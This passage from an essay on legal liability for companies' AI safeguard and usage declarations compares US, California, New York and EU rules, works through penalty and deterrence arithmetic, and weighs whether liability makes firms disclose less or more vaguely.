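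CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An inquiry like this can end without a case, but it suggests that the FTC believes it has authority over companies' statements about their AI safeguards.

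The bank in the running example falls outside the FTC's powers because Congress left banks to their own regulators, who enforce a similar ban on deception. The legal position is stronger in Europe. Under the EU's general data protection law (GDPR), a bank must tell applicants if it makes certain decisions about them by automated means alone, and a false claim that staff review every refusal would conceal such decisions. EU consumer law also has a provision that closely fits AI usage files. A trader misleads consumers if it announces that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it, as long as the commitment is firm and verifiable.

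| Rule | Whom it covers | Most it can cost | Does it reach a bank's voluntary file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Large developers of such models | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Suppliers of the models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
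| American law on deceptive practices | Nearly every business, through various regulators | Often only an order at first | Yes, but no regulator has used it on a coded file |
| EU consumer law | Any business that deals with consumers | Varies by country | Yes, if the claim is firm and verifiable |
| GDPR | Any organisation that handles personal data | 4% of turnover or €20 million | Partly, through the duty to disclose automated decisions |

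Under the EU test of firmness, the more informative a declaration is, the more likely the law is to cover it. In Mitschke's example file, nobody could verify `stance: human-first`, so breaking it would have no legal consequences. `oversight: mandatory` might just qualify if a court accepted one of its several meanings. A declaration that an employee reads every refused application before the letter goes out would qualify easily.

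Business customers can enforce a vendor's declaration by contract, without relying on regulators. A clinic could copy the vendor's line about not training on customers' data into its contract and set a fixed sum payable for any breach. Agreeing in advance what a breach is worth avoids the problem that defeated the plaintiffs against Amazon. An individual loan applicant lacks the bargaining power to get such a term.

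### What a real penalty does to the decision to lie

The fine against Google shows how large a penalty has to be. The rule given earlier weighs the gain from a lie against the expected penalty. With an even chance of discovery, a $22.5 million fine would have deterred Google only if it expected to earn less than $11.25 million from the cookies. Google's revenue in 2012 was about $50 billion, so it took in the amount of the fine roughly every four hours. J. Thomas Rosch, the commissioner who dissented, called the sum "de minimis", according to Ifrah Law's *With $22.5 Million Google Settlement, FTC Sends a Clear Message*. Google maintained that it had set the cookies by accident, in which case it did not weigh the gain against the penalty.

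Most companies would not have faced even that fine. The FTC could impose it because Google was already under a 2011 order that settled an earlier privacy case. A company that makes a deceptive statement for the first time usually receives only an order, and pays a penalty only if it later breaks that order. Otherwise, it mainly faces legal fees, bad publicity and years of supervision. TRUSTe did pay $200,000 in its settlement, but that was less than $200 for each yearly check it had skipped.

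The way a law counts violations matters more than the maximum penalty it states. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for the smallest of the large developers it covers, while 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. Under California's general unfair competition law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a lender falsely told 1,000 Californian applicants that a person had reviewed their cases, and a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, the lender could owe $2.5 million. A lie that brought in $60,000 would then be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught were below 2.4%.

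### Does liability discourage publishing?

Critics of strict enforcement argue that it leads companies to disclose less. After the Google settlement, Ed Black, the head of a computer industry association, warned of "a very real risk of disincentivizing voluntary privacy disclosures in the future", as Ifrah Law reports. The FTC's 2015 case against Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers' phones for retailers, supports the argument better. Nomi's privacy policy promised that people could opt out online or in the shops that used its service. The online opt-out worked, but the shops offered none. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because Nomi had no legal duty to offer an opt-out, and the case arose only because it had promised one.

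*The Dark Side of In re Nomi* (2017), a paper from the law and economics institute ICLE, also criticizes how the FTC makes law through settlements. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but other companies treat settlements like precedents. If the FTC repeats a claim about what consumers expect in enough settlements, the claim may become a general rule that no court has examined.

The P3P record contains signs of the same fear. Benjamin Wright, the lawyer behind the `DSA` token, told W3C's mailing list that P3P was "legally dangerous". Wenning replied that a company whose practices matched its declaration had little to worry about. This holds for a company that knows its own practices, but Wachovia did not know it had a P3P file, and many app developers do not know what data their apps send.

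Liability might lead an honest company to publish nothing. Suppose a firm tries to be accurate but has a 5% chance of publishing a mistake that somebody catches, and the penalty for a false declaration is $400,000. Publishing then has an expected cost of $20,000. If an accurate declaration would bring in only $10,000 of business, the firm is better off without one. Halving the penalty would let the firm break even, but would also halve the deterrent for liars.

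Defenders of liability have three main replies, and each solves part of the problem.

A legal duty to publish can keep companies from avoiding liability by staying silent. Commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information have had to post a privacy policy since 2004, so they could not lawfully respond to the FTC's cases by taking their policies down. But a duty to publish does not prevent vagueness. Lawyers responded with phrases such as "third parties", which Libert found throughout the privacy policies he audited. The duty also needs enforcement, as the patchy response to the E-Government Act showed.

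Fixed definitions make it safer for a publisher to commit itself, because it knows exactly what its words mean. American financial companies have used a standard privacy notice since 2009. Cranor describes it as a table that seven federal agencies spent five years developing with the help of consumer research. A company that gives up its own wording and uses the notice properly is treated as having met its legal duty to disclose. But fixed definitions are rigid. Medine thought that P3P might lead some companies to stop practices they could not describe in its code, which could improve privacy but could also end harmless practices that the designers overlooked. Five years is also a long time in AI, and lenders, hospitals and newspapers would each need their own table.

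The law can treat a mistake that a company corrects more leniently than a lie. Until 2023 California gave businesses 30 days to fix a privacy violation after the state notified them, and Sephora paid because it did not fix its violation in that time. If every company could count on such a period, a dishonest one could publish a false file, wait for the regulator's letter and then correct the file without penalty. A safer rule would protect companies that find and report their own errors, and reduce the penalty for those that, like Wachovia, promptly fix errors that others point out. SB 53 instead excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which helps careful companies but leaves courts to decide what counts as reasonable.

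Evidence from prose policies supports the objection that liability makes declarations vague. The claim that it also makes companies stay silent is weaker. P3P's publishers faced almost no enforcement, yet thousands of them sent meaningless strings, so freedom from liability did not make them candid. Nobody has measured how many companies stay silent out of legal fear. Their silence would also do limited harm to a loan applicant, who is better off with no declaration than with one its publisher was unwilling to stand behind.

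Liability can also push a company towards a narrower claim instead of a vaguer one. A bank that is not sure about its credit-card business might declare only that a member of staff reads every mortgage refusal, but it can do so only if the format allows such a specific claim. If the format also accepts a vague term such as `human-first`, a nervous lawyer may find it easier to choose that instead.
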